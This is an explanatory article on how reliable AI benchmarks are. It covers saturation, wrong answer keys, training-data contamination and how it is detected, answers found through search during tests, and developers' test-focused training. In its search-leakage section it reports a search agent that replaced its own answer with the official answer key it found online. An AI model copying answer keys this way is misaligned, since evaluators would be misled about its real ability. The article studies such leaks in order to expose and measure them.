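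Many public leaderboards are also incomplete or out of date, and the study's appendix lists GPQA Diamond as having 564 questions instead of 198. Correcting the count raises the benchmark's 2025 index from 0.80 to 0.88 but doesn't change its label.

### Comparing models question by question

Because two models answer the same questions, a tester who has both sets of answers can compare them question by question and detect smaller gaps than the index can. The index treats the models' scores as if they came from different tests.

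Suppose model A misses eight of the 198 questions and model B misses 14. A leads by six questions, or three percentage points. The usual formula gives a standard error of about four and a half questions for that lead, so it could easily be luck.

Now suppose that B also missed all eight questions that A missed. The models then differ on only six questions, all of which A got right. If the two were equally good, each of these six would be like a coin toss, and the chance that the same model would get all six right is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, so this result is fairly good evidence that A is better.

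The result depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. If they shared only four mistakes, B would have missed ten questions that A got right, and A would have missed four that B got right. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Launch tables show only the scores, which are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which case applies.

This method can't separate the first and fifth models in OpenAI's table, which are only four or five questions apart. Even if the leader got all five right and the other model got them all wrong, the chance of such a result between equal models would be about 6%. Repeated runs can establish only which model does better on these 198 questions, not on another 198.

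The same arithmetic makes it hard to show that a future model is better. GPT-6 Astra missed about eight questions. To beat it convincingly in a single run, a successor would have to answer at least six of those eight correctly without missing any that Astra got right, for a score of 99%. If the answer key is wrong on three of the eight, even a model that knows the subject perfectly would be marked correct on only five, one fewer than it needs.

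### How wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts faulty questions into three kinds. Some are ambiguous, some have a wrong answer in the key, and some have a grading fault, such as a program accepting "4" but not "4.00". Grading faults matter little when the answer is a letter, but three-quarters of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam ask for a short written answer.

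If a share *e* of the questions have wrong keys, a model that always gives the true answer will score 1 − *e*. If the faulty questions instead leave it to choose blindly among *m* equally plausible options, its average score will be

1 − *e* + *e* / *m*.

MMLU-Redux, a manual recheck of questions from all 57 MMLU subjects, estimated that about 6.5% of the test contains errors. Some are copying mistakes, such as an answer that is B in the original source but C in MMLU. Other questions leave out information needed to answer them. If every error were a wrong answer key, the maximum score would be 93.5%. If every error instead left two plausible options, a model that guessed between them could expect almost 97%. The best MMLU score in the table, 90.8%, is therefore about three to six points below the maximum.

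**GPQA Diamond** was checked much more carefully. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, it contains only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. But the validators averaged 81% on Diamond, not 100%, so the rule must have been looser. It also admitted questions that one expert answered correctly and the other got wrong because of a mistake that could be identified afterwards. If the 81% is an average over two validators per question, only one of the two agreed with the answer key on roughly 38% of the questions.

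*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used statistics to look for faulty questions. Its method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then flags questions on which the pattern of answers favours an option other than the official one. It flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it could analyse (3.6%), slightly below the 4.6% rate across all the tests in the audit. On these six questions, weaker models guessed almost at random while stronger ones agreed on an option the official key marks wrong. This could mean either that the key is wrong or that the option is an excellent distractor, and few people know enough to tell which.

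According to Labindex, Epoch AI has a higher estimate, that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or 16 of them, may be invalid. If the answer key were wrong on all 16, someone who answered every question correctly would score 92%, and every model in OpenAI's row scored higher than that. Either the estimate is too high, or the faults are milder than wrong keys, or the models are giving the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because they make the same mistakes as the question writers or because they have seen the key.

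In the milder case, where each of the 16 questions leaves two equally plausible options, a perfect model would average 182 + 8 = 190 correct answers, or 96.0%. GPT-6 Astra's published score is also 96.0%. The assumptions are too rough for the exact match to mean much, but the leading models quite possibly have no room left to improve on this test.

**Humanity's Last Exam** probably has a much higher error rate. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse, using human review and AI tools, concluded that the published literature contradicts about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers or shows them to be misleading. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer in full. Phan and colleagues later ran their own review of biology,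 chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

The method of selecting questions helps to explain these rates. An exact-answer question went forward only if every test model got it wrong, and a wrong key makes every competent model "wrong". Suppose that 5% of submitted questions had bad keys and that 95% of those defeated all the models, while only 15% of sound questions did. Among the questions that passed, the share with bad keys would be

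0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.0475 / 0.19 = 25%.

The three input percentages are invented, but together they give a pass rate of 19% for submissions, close to the actual rate of 13,000 questions out of more than 70,000 attempts. Later human review should have removed some of the bad questions. Any test that keeps only the questions models fail will have this problem to some degree.

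If experts disputed 18% of the answers across the whole exam, the highest score a model could earn by answering correctly could be around 82%. The best models are still well short of that, so errors in the answer key don't yet hide the differences between them, but they may within a year or two. Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. That figure is hard to reconcile with either audit, and Phan and colleagues report no comparable result. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now lists a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond.

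One widely quoted figure on faulty questions is almost certainly a misreading. Stanford HAI writes that "invalid question rates" range from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems. The numbers come from *Fantastic Bugs*, whose method selects the 50 most suspicious questions in a test for an expert to check. The axis of Stanford HAI's chart is labeled "Precision@50", meaning the share of those 50 that turned out to be invalid. The bars may even be counts, since 42 invalid questions out of 50 would be 84%, the best result Stanford HAI reports for the method. Under either reading, the figures cover only the 50 selected questions, so they are not error rates for the whole test.

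A test can have a low ceiling even if its answer key contains no mistakes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* argues that no model can reliably produce an answer that depends on information missing from the question. In the paper's plot of top scores against the saturation index, the saturated mathematics tests all had near-perfect scores, while two question-answering tests, which are more ambiguous, had levelled off well below 100%. This pattern fits the argument, but poor grading or real weaknesses in the models could also produce it.

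### Has the task been mastered?

Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation is neutral and can even be good news, whereas the usual complaint about it assumes that the purpose of a test is to rank models. If a test is valid and models converge near its ceiling, they may have learned to do what it measures. A driving test, for example, can work well without separating excellent drivers. GPQA Diamond now shows fairly clearly that at least six models can answer hard science exam questions.

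A test looks saturated when models have mastered what it measures, and also when its questions are too few or too easy to detect real differences between them. Scores alone can't distinguish the two cases, but other evidence can help.

If the leading models all miss the same few questions and agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong, and a human expert can check it. If each model misses different questions, and misses them on some runs but not others, none has fully mastered the material. A tester can also ask each question several times with the options in a different order. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a method called CircularEval, in which a model gets the point only if it answers correctly under every rotation of the options. This lowers the chance of getting a four-option question right by blind guessing from 1 in 4 to 1 in 256. A model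 that has mastered the questions should score only slightly lower than it would with a single ordering.

A model's written solution to a question it gets right may also contain information that the score leaves out. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutions, tested this by recreating saturation with past models. For each half-year, the researchers classed a question as easy if the three strongest earlier models had all answered it correctly. They then used newer models' correct solutions to the easy questions to try to predict how well each model would do on the harder ones.

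The best method had a language model compare two solutions at a time. Across 16 newer models and four subjects, its squared prediction error was about a fifth that of a baseline using only the saturated scores. The models therefore differed in ability even where every answer was correct. In science, where the questions included GPQA Diamond, hiding the written reasoning from the model judging the solutions more than tripled its error.

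However, the baseline was easy to beat because it assigned every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, and new models are usually better. The method was also unreliable from one half-year to the next. In mathematics and science, it failed to improve on the baseline in four of ten tests between early 2024 and early 2026. It badly underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, when an accurate warning would have been most useful. It also works best with a model's complete reasoning, which the developers of the leading commercial models often don't release.

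A more direct check is to give models with similar scores a harder task in the same field. OpenAI's September table allows a rough version of this check because it also includes Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 research tasks that a model carries out on a computer.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 52.6% |
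| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 21.4% |

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 have identical scores on GPQA Diamond but are more than 22 points apart on the research tasks, a gap of nearly three standard errors even with only 70 tasks. Sol scores higher than both on the exam and lower than both on the tasks. Part of the difference must come from skill with software rather than knowledge of science, so all five models may still have mastered GPQA's questions, but these results show that GPQA Diamond is not a reliable way to choose a model for laboratory work.

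## How test questions and answers reach a model

A model can do better on an exam than on new work in the same subject because it has already seen the exam. The questions can reach the model by several routes, some much harder to detect than others.

### Routes into the training data

The simplest route is a copy on a web page. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that medical tests circulate on revision sites, forums and question banks, as well as in the online repositories where researchers share them. A test's creators can ask people to register before downloading it, but *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar et al., 2025) points out that anyone who has registered can upload a public copy.

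People also quote test questions. Research papers often print a few samples, blog posts about a hard exam may discuss several more, and programmers sometimes include the questions when they publish their testing code.

Reworded questions are harder to trace. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, searched several public training sets for them. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, contained reworded versions of 21 of the 164 tasks in HumanEval, a programming test. This can happen without anyone copying the test. A model that has learned test questions can produce variations on them when asked for practice material, and a developer who trains a new model on that material passes them on.

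The same search found much less overlap with MMLU. Two sets of instruction examples each contained about 75 of its questions in some form, or 0.5% of the test. Some of those matches are debatable. For example, MMLU asks what meat goes in a traditional Reuben sandwich, and the matching training example describes the sandwich, including the corned beef, and then asks the same question. A model that learns the answer from that example has seen a test question, but it has also learned the kind of fact MMLU is supposed to test.

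Outsiders who test a model can reveal their questions to its developer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

### Searching the training data

A developer can look for test questions in its data before training, usually by searching for long runs of identical text. Yang and colleagues note that OpenAI counted 13 consecutive words as a match when checking GPT-3's data, and 50 characters when checking GPT-4's. OpenAI found a quarter of HumanEval in GPT-4's training data, and Meta classed more than 10% of MMLU's test questions as highly contaminated for Llama 2.

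Text matching can raise false alarms on multiple-choice tests, because unrelated questions often share a list of options such as "True, True" and "False, False". It can also miss a question that someone has reworded.

Yang and colleagues tested how much a model could gain from training on test questions that a matching program would miss. They had a strong language model reword MMLU questions, and reword again any that the program still recognised. They then trained two Llama 2 models on the reworded test, going through it 16 times, and tested them on the original questions.

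| What the model trained on | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.3% | 54.8% |
| Questions and options in Chinese | 74.3% | 80.9% |
| Reworded questions and options | 82.0% | 85.9% |
| Reworded questions, original options | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| The exact test | 100% | 100% |

The larger model, which has 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), came within a point of GPT-4's 86.4% after training on reworded questions and options. Training on the questions in Chinese raised its score on the English test by 26 points, so translating them offered little protection either.

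This was a deliberate worst case. Each reworded question appeared 16 times with little else around it, whereas a real training set might contain one once or twice among trillions of words. The experiment shows that a developer could inflate a score this way without being detected by matching, but not how often that has happened. Matching ten-word sequences scored zero at detecting the reworded questions, largely because the researchers had rejected rewordings that the program recognised.

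Comparing meanings works better than comparing words, but it is hard to decide how similar two questions must be to count as a match. A cutoff that suited abstract algebra missed reworded sociology questions, while a lower one produced many false matches in algebra. Yang and colleagues got better results by asking GPT-4 whether any of the training examples most similar to a test question were the same question. All of these checks require the training data, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models.

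### Looking for memory in the model

A tester who can't see the training data has to look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. One method presents the same question with its options in every possible order and compares the probability the model assigns to each version. If the published order has the highest probability, the model may have memorised it. With four options there are 24 orders, so the published order would rank first about 4% of the time if every order were equally likely to do so. But question writers often list numbers from smallest to largest, and a model may assign that order a higher probability without having seen the question.

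The method takes much more computation as the number of options grows, because ten options have more than 3.6 million possible orders. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) suggest showing only two options at a time, which leaves 12 ordered pairs for a four-option question and 90 for a ten-option one. Both versions require the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

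Another method hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to fill it in. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 reproduced the missing MMLU option word for word 57% of the time, and ChatGPT 52%. Knowing the subject doesn't usually tell you which wrong answer the question writer chose, so these rates are fairly good evidence that the models had seen MMLU. However, some options are easy to guess. If three are "True, True", "False, False" and "True, False", the fourth is obvious. To know how much of the 57% came from memory, a tester would need the rate on similar questions that the model could not have seen.

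### A test of the detectors

Hidayat and colleagues deliberately leaked questions to test how well such methods work. For each of four small open models, they picked 600 questions that the model had answered incorrectly and whose wording it had assigned unusually low probability, so it was unlikely to have seen them before. They trained the model on 300 of them for ten passes, then ran each detector on all 600. They did this separately for MMLU and for HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

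They measured each detector by its F1 score, which combines recall (the share of leaked questions it flags) with precision (the share of flagged questions that really leaked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector that flagged all 600 questions would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, for an F1 score of 66.7%. The next table gives the MMLU results. The first detector tests whether the model can still answer when given only the last seven words of the question. The last detector prompts the model to write out the options.

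| Model | Last seven words | All option orders | Pairs of options | Writing out options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 55.7% | 82.8% | 86.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 56.9% | 78.6% | 82.7% | 81.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 68.6% | 85.1% | 83.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama 8B | 50.5% | 83.6% | 84.3% | 84.1% |

On three of the four models, the seven-word method did worse than flagging everything. The other methods did better, but could still make many mistakes. With the last method's F1 score of 82% on Qwen 7B, if it found all 300 leaked questions, it also wrongly flagged about 130 of the 300 clean ones. It did much better on HellaSwag, scoring 96% to 100%, probably in part because HellaSwag's options are long and hard to reproduce by chance.

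Hidayat and colleagues then applied the last method to all of MMLU, using existing models without any deliberate leak. The method flagged a question if the model could reproduce even one of the four options. They report that it flagged 35% of the test for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, more for Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, and very little for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For 6,547 of the 14,042 questions (46.6%), at least one model both reproduced an option and answered correctly.

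Many of the flagged questions came from Moral Scenarios, a subject where almost every question has the same four options, such as "Wrong, Not wrong". A model can reproduce those options after seeing a few other questions of the same kind, so the flagged share does not measure how much of MMLU is contaminated. The flagged questions also did not clearly raise scores. GPT-4o answered 87% of them correctly, slightly below its usual score of about 88% on the whole test.

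When Hidayat and colleagues removed the 6,547 questions, scores fell. Qwen 7B's fell by up to 8% in science and mathematics. But this method lowers scores even if no model has memorised anything, because it removes questions that models got right. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a tester removes 20 of those 70. Its score falls from 70% to 62.5% (50 out of 80). When the researchers instead removed every flagged question, whether or not models had answered it correctly, some models' scores rose. The ranking of the models changed little under either method.

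### Comparing old and new questions

A tester can avoid these problems by writing new questions and checking whether the model does worse on them than on the old ones. The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard.

*MMLU-CF*, a Microsoft Research project by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), is a replacement for MMLU with 20,000 four-option questions, half of them kept private. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on the private half, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. The researchers present this 14.6-point drop as evidence that their test is both harder and free of contamination, but the drop alone does not show how much comes from each.

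They made the questions harder on purpose. Starting with 2.7 million questions from public websites, they had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of those that survived cleaning on a scale from 0 to 9, and chose mostly questions rated around 6. Nearly a third of the original MMLU questions rate below 4. After GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude had checked the quality of the selected questions, the researchers made three changes. They reworded each question, shuffled its options, and in about half of cases replaced one option with "None of the other choices". They also measured GPT-4o after each change:

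| Questions | GPT-4o's score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% | – |
| MMLU-CF before any changes | 79.8% | −8.2 |
| Reworded | 78.6% | −1.2 |
| Reworded and shuffled | 77.9% | −0.7 |
| Reworded and shuffled, with some options replaced | 73.4% | −4.5 |

The last step mostly makes the task harder, because when "None of the other choices" replaces the correct answer, the model has to reject every other option instead of recognising the right one. Rewording and shuffling come closest to testing memory. Together they lowered GPT-4o's score by only 1.9 points, and some of that drop could come from clumsy rewording.

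The 8.2-point drop from MMLU to the unchanged new questions is the hardest to explain, because the new questions were harder but GPT-4o may also have lost an advantage from having seen MMLU. When Zhao and colleagues made the same three changes to MMLU itself, GPT-4o's score fell further than it had on their own questions, which suggests that it had memorised some of the original wording. So contamination could explain between almost none and about ten points of the 14.6-point drop. Difficulty probably explains most of it, given how the researchers chose the questions.

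Errors in the new test may also lower scores. One of the paper's sample questions asks which of four numbers is not valid in the programming language Java and gives "033D" as the answer, but Java accepts all four.

Comparing two models' score drops is more informative than measuring one, because both models face the same change in difficulty. Qwen2-72B beat Gemma2-27B by seven points on MMLU (82.3% against 75.2%) but scored slightly lower on MMLU-CF (63.7% against 63.9%). Contamination could explain why Qwen2 lost its lead, but Qwen2 might also have had more trouble with the replaced options.

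The private half is meant to expose later leaks. Before the researchers released the public half, almost every model's scores on the two halves were within a point of each other, and GPT-4o scored 73.4% on both. With 10,000 questions in each half, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.6 points at that score, so a gap of more than about 1.2 points would be a warning sign. But both halves came from public websites, and a model's training data may include the original pages. That would raise both scores, so the comparison would not detect it, and "contamination-free" is too strong a description of the test.

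### Answers found during the test

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues gave three of Perplexity's search agents questions from Humanity's Last Exam to measure how often a web search turns up a test's answers. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the exam on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent worked out an incorrect answer, then found the official one and used it instead.

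To check that these questions weren't just easier, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and asked them again. Accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the copies added about half a point to the agents' overall scores. On GPQA, the agents found copies in 2% to 4% of attempts but scored no higher on those than on the rest, perhaps because they could already answer most questions without searching.

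Wang and colleagues' 2026 study used six medical tests and mainly examined an agent called Tongyi Deep Research. The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exams. It scored 87% overall on MedMCQA. A calculation from the study's published figures gives a score of about 85% on the questions whose answers it had not found.

The study's main result is that such leaks can raise scores by up to 4%. That figure seems to come from 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on those for which its search returned no suspicious web addresses. But a suspicious address often revealed nothing, and the agent found the answer to only three of the 149 questions. Even if it would have got all three wrong without the leaks, they added only two points to its score.

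A high leak rate can also have little effect on the score. In the same study, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. The leak makes the 99% useless as evidence of how well Gemini researches medical questions, but it can't have added more than about two points.

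### Anthropic's blocklist

Anthropic tried to prevent such leaks when it tested Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam with web search. The model's system card lists more than 70 web addresses blocked in both its search tool and its page-reading tool. The list gives an idea of how widely a popular test spreads, and includes Hugging Face and seven apparent mirrors of it, the exam's own website, the article about it in *Nature*, several homework-sharing sites, posts on X, and a page on the shopping site AliExpress. Anthropic also blocked code search engines, a web archive and a translation service because they could show a model a blocked page's contents under a different address.

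A list can only block pages that someone has already found, so Anthropic also had Claude Opus 5 read every transcript and flag cases where Fable 5.1 seemed to have retrieved an answer from a page about the exam. Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong but did not publish how many there were with the result, which makes it hard to judge how much of a problem remained.

Marking them all as wrong is strict, because the model might have solved some of the questions anyway. For example, according to Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, an improved check found 11 leaked solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. The correction lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

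Another possible defence is to let the model see only pages from before the test's release. Search engines' date filters are not reliable enough for this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that later information got through in updated articles, links to related content and pages with wrong dates. The study used forecasting questions, whose outcomes the model should not know. The model's average squared error was 0.10 with the leaked pages and 0.24 without them.

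### What developers disclose, and what a clean result means

The disclosures for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2 included a matching rule or an overlap rate that outsiders could criticise. Anthropic was much vaguer about the training data for Fable 5.1. It listed "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods but did not explain whether or how it removed test questions.

Anthropic was more open about ArXivMath, a test that takes new problems each month from the summaries of recent mathematics papers. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools on the 49 problems from June 2026. The model's training data also runs into June 2026, and Anthropic warns that it may include some of the same summaries, though the company had not checked. New questions protect against contamination only if they are newer than the training data, and developers now update that data often enough that a test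 can lose this protection within months.

There is little public evidence about contamination in the training of the strongest 2026 models. Outsiders can't search the training data and often can't see the probabilities a model assigns to text. The best experiments used small open models or models from 2023 and 2024. The search studies are more recent, but they examine what a model looked up during a test rather than what it learned in training.

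A check that finds nothing is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Matching can miss paraphrases and translations, and a model may have learned an answer without memorising the order or wording of the options. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model trained on reworded copies of a test, and that a check would detect this 20% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. After a clean result, the chance that the model trained on the copies is still

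0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.40 / 0.875 = 46%.

These percentages are invented. A developer's statement that it found no contamination is hard to interpret unless the developer also explains what contamination its check could have detected.

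## Training for a kind of test without its questions

A developer can remove every copy of a test from its training data and still prepare a model for that test. Test-task training uses material that resembles a test in format or subject but does not contain its questions. To prepare a model for the earlier question about the price of a coat, a developer might use this one:

> A town's population falls by 10% in one year and grows by 10% in the next. How does it compare with the population at the start?
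> (A) 1% smaller  (B) The same  (C) 1% larger  (D) 10% smaller

The answer is A, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. A model that trains on thousands of such questions may learn that successive percentage changes don't cancel. It may also learn that "the same" is often a tempting wrong answer and that the expected reply is a single letter. A search for copied text would find nothing, because the two questions share no long run of words.

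### How developers do it

Some of the most detailed public accounts come from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which releases much of its training data with its models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes two phases of pre-training. The first 20 trillion tokens were meant to give broad coverage, while the last five trillion focused on "high-quality data and benchmark accuracy".

NVIDIA made about 3.5 million questions in the style of MMLU. It started with MMLU's auxiliary training set, which contains questions from other multiple-choice tests. One language model wrote new questions similar to each of these. Another model answered each new question several times, explaining its choice, and NVIDIA kept only the answers that agreed with the majority.

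The new questions had little measurable effect. NVIDIA trained a nearly finished smaller model on another 100 billion tokens, including one billion from the new questions, and its MMLU score rose from 77.22% to 77.51%. That is about 41 more correct answers out of 14,000, which could easily be luck. NVIDIA also cites a rise from 53.3% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, as a sign of better reasoning, but that is one more problem solved out of 30.

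Developers can also match a test's subjects. NVIDIA generated questions in microeconomics, macroeconomics, econometrics and formal logic, which are all MMLU subjects. It doesn't say that it chose them for that reason, but the match is probably not a coincidence. For programming, NVIDIA does say that it extracted 91 concepts from the HumanEval test and had a model write about 14 million new problems around them. For a separate set of coding problems, it removed anything too similar to HumanEval and three other tests. A developer can filter out copies of test questions and still deliberately prepare a model for the same tests.

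NVIDIA went further in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026), generating questions from the training portions of many public benchmarks but not the test portions. It called the result "benchmark-oriented synthetic data". Adding this data raised one model's score on MMLU-Pro from 64.8% to 66.6% and on GPQA from 30.8% to 41.9%. The GPQA scores match 61 and 83 correct answers out of 198, the number of questions in GPQA Diamond, so that was probably the test used. The 22-question gain is unlikely to be luck alone, but the model started only six percentage points above chance, so part of the gain may have come from learning to work towards one of the listed answers.

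Reinforcement learning is another way to prepare a model. The model attempts a question several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Multiple-choice questions suit this method because they are easy to grade.

The least visible form of test-task training is choosing data by benchmark results. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The researchers train one model on each candidate selection of data, test all the models on the same benchmarks, and compare their average ranks across those benchmarks. This procedure favours whatever text helps with exams, even if no exam question enters the training data. In a sample of 10,000 web documents, one of the paper's automatic filters gave its highest score to a forum user's request for help with a logic exercise.

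### The equal-preparation experiment

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tried to measure how much of the progress on benchmarks came from such preparation. They studied 56 open models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters that had only been pre-trained, and compared those from before and after November 2023. They chose that date because around then developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding example instructions and answers to pre-training. Google and Meta had also chosen the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly through extensive benchmark comparisons.

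Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers compared models at equal compute. They estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this rule, Llama 3 8B, with 15 trillion tokens, used 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and Llama 2 70B, with two trillion, used 8.4 × 10²³. They then fitted the formula

*A* = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r*.

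Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is compute and *r* is the chance level. Scores start to rise above chance at *c*ₑ, and *α* is how fast they rise after that. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems. The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training and tested them again. For MMLU they used the auxiliary set of about 100,000 questions that NVIDIA later built on, and for GSM8K they used about 600,000 mathematics examples.

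| Test | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, options not listed | 0.1 | – |
| ARC, lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, options not listed | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag, lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |

At least 93% of the newer models' lead on MMLU and 97% of their lead on GSM8K disappeared. None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant, and on MMLU the older models were slightly ahead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models scored higher mainly because they had trained more on the test task.

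The extra training didn't erase all differences between models. Models with more compute still scored higher, and the formula explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94%. The researchers also reproduced the gap by training copies of older models on the MMLU material. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points, but after both groups received further training, the gap was only 0.6 points.

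The ARC and HellaSwag results help separate preparation from contamination. These tests normally compare the probabilities a model assigns to each full answer, without listing the options. Newer models had almost no lead over older ones in that format, but led by more than 11 points when the researchers listed the same answers with letters. A model that had memorised the answers should have had an advantage in both formats. When the researchers removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' lead on that test almost disappeared too.

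Restricting access to a test's questions doesn't prevent this kind of preparation. GPQA's questions are available only on request, which the team behind the Open LLM Leaderboard had cited as a reason to think models weren't contaminated. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a lead on GPQA that shrank to 0.2 points or less after equal preparation. That result is weaker than the one for MMLU because most of these models probably scored close to chance on GPQA.

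On MMLU-Pro the lead shrank by only 19%, to 2.4 points, perhaps partly because the extra training had mostly used four-option questions. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options per question, the remaining lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. But real improvement in the newer models could also explain some of the remaining lead.

The experiment tested models from 2021 to mid-2024, none of them a leading commercial system, so it is best read as a record of that period. It measured progress at equal compute, so it doesn't imply that the best models had stopped improving. Comparing models this way can also hide practical gains. For example, Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B and was much cheaper to run.

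### Later tests, including reasoning models

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. It measured how well pairs of benchmarks agreed on the order of the models using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 when all models were given equal preparation. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on average on the order of 76% of model pairs before the preparation and 88% after it.

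This supports the idea that uneven preparation distorts rankings, but two of the three researchers had worked on the original experiment, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) provides a more independent check on models trained to reason. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several versions that other teams had trained further. In direct tests of mathematics, those versions scored on average 27 points higher than the original.

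Wang and Heckel then prepared every model in two steps. They first used reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. Next they trained on the test questions without the answer key, rewarding each answer that matched the one the model gave most often. Every model received the same treatment, so none gained an unfair advantage over the others by seeing the questions. They also trained models on half of one test and found very similar scores on the other half.

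The 27-point lead almost disappeared, and the original model beat some of the improved ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from solutions written by a much stronger model, was an exception and kept a consistent lead. Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that learning from a strong model can add reasoning ability that remains an advantage when all models are equally prepared. The 2024 result for MMLU therefore doesn't apply to every kind of reasoning model.

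The choice of training material also affects scores. When Wang and Heckel used ordinary training on 1,000 worked solutions instead, one model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on where the solutions came from. Comparing models after giving them all the same preparation can therefore favour whichever model the material happens to suit.

### Learning the subject or learning the test

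If two models score the same after the same preparation, the one that scored lower before may already have had the ability and only needed to learn how to show it. The preparation may instead have taught it the ability, in which case the other model's original lead was real.

For MMLU, the first explanation is more likely. Wang and Heckel note that the auxiliary training set is mostly reading comprehension, so it can't have taught the older models much law or medicine. The GSM8K result is much more ambiguous, because 600,000 mathematics examples could teach a model a lot of mathematics. Wang and Heckel's experiment is also ambiguous, because it gave the original model the kind of training that had produced some of the improved models.

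Answering lettered questions seems to be a separate skill. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model learned to produce facts in different formats during training. The model could complete sentences by step 70,000 and answer open questions by step 85,000, but it couldn't handle multiple-choice questions until step 99,000. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a small multilingual model, cites the similar case of SmolLM2, which beat random guessing on MMLU's lettered questions only after training on six trillion tokens, although its score without listed options had levelled off much earlier.

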